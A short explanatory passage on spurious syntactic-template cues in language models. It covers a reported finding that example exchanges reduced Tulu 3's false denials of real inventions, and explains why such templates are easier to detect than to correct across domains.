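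Developers can sometimes weaken a cue's effect without retraining. When Murray and colleagues put example exchanges before the invention questions, Tulu 3 denied real inventions less often, even when the examples were denials. Adding examples makes every prompt longer and leaves the learned link in place.

Syntactic templates should be easier to find than many other cues, because a tagger can list them and a program can count how often each occurs in each domain. Correcting them is harder, because a developer has to decide what counts as a domain and then write natural prompts that fit a pattern from another domain. "How is Paris governed?" easily fits the pattern of "Where is Paris located?", but the patterns of many instructions for summarising an article would make no sense in questions about a city.
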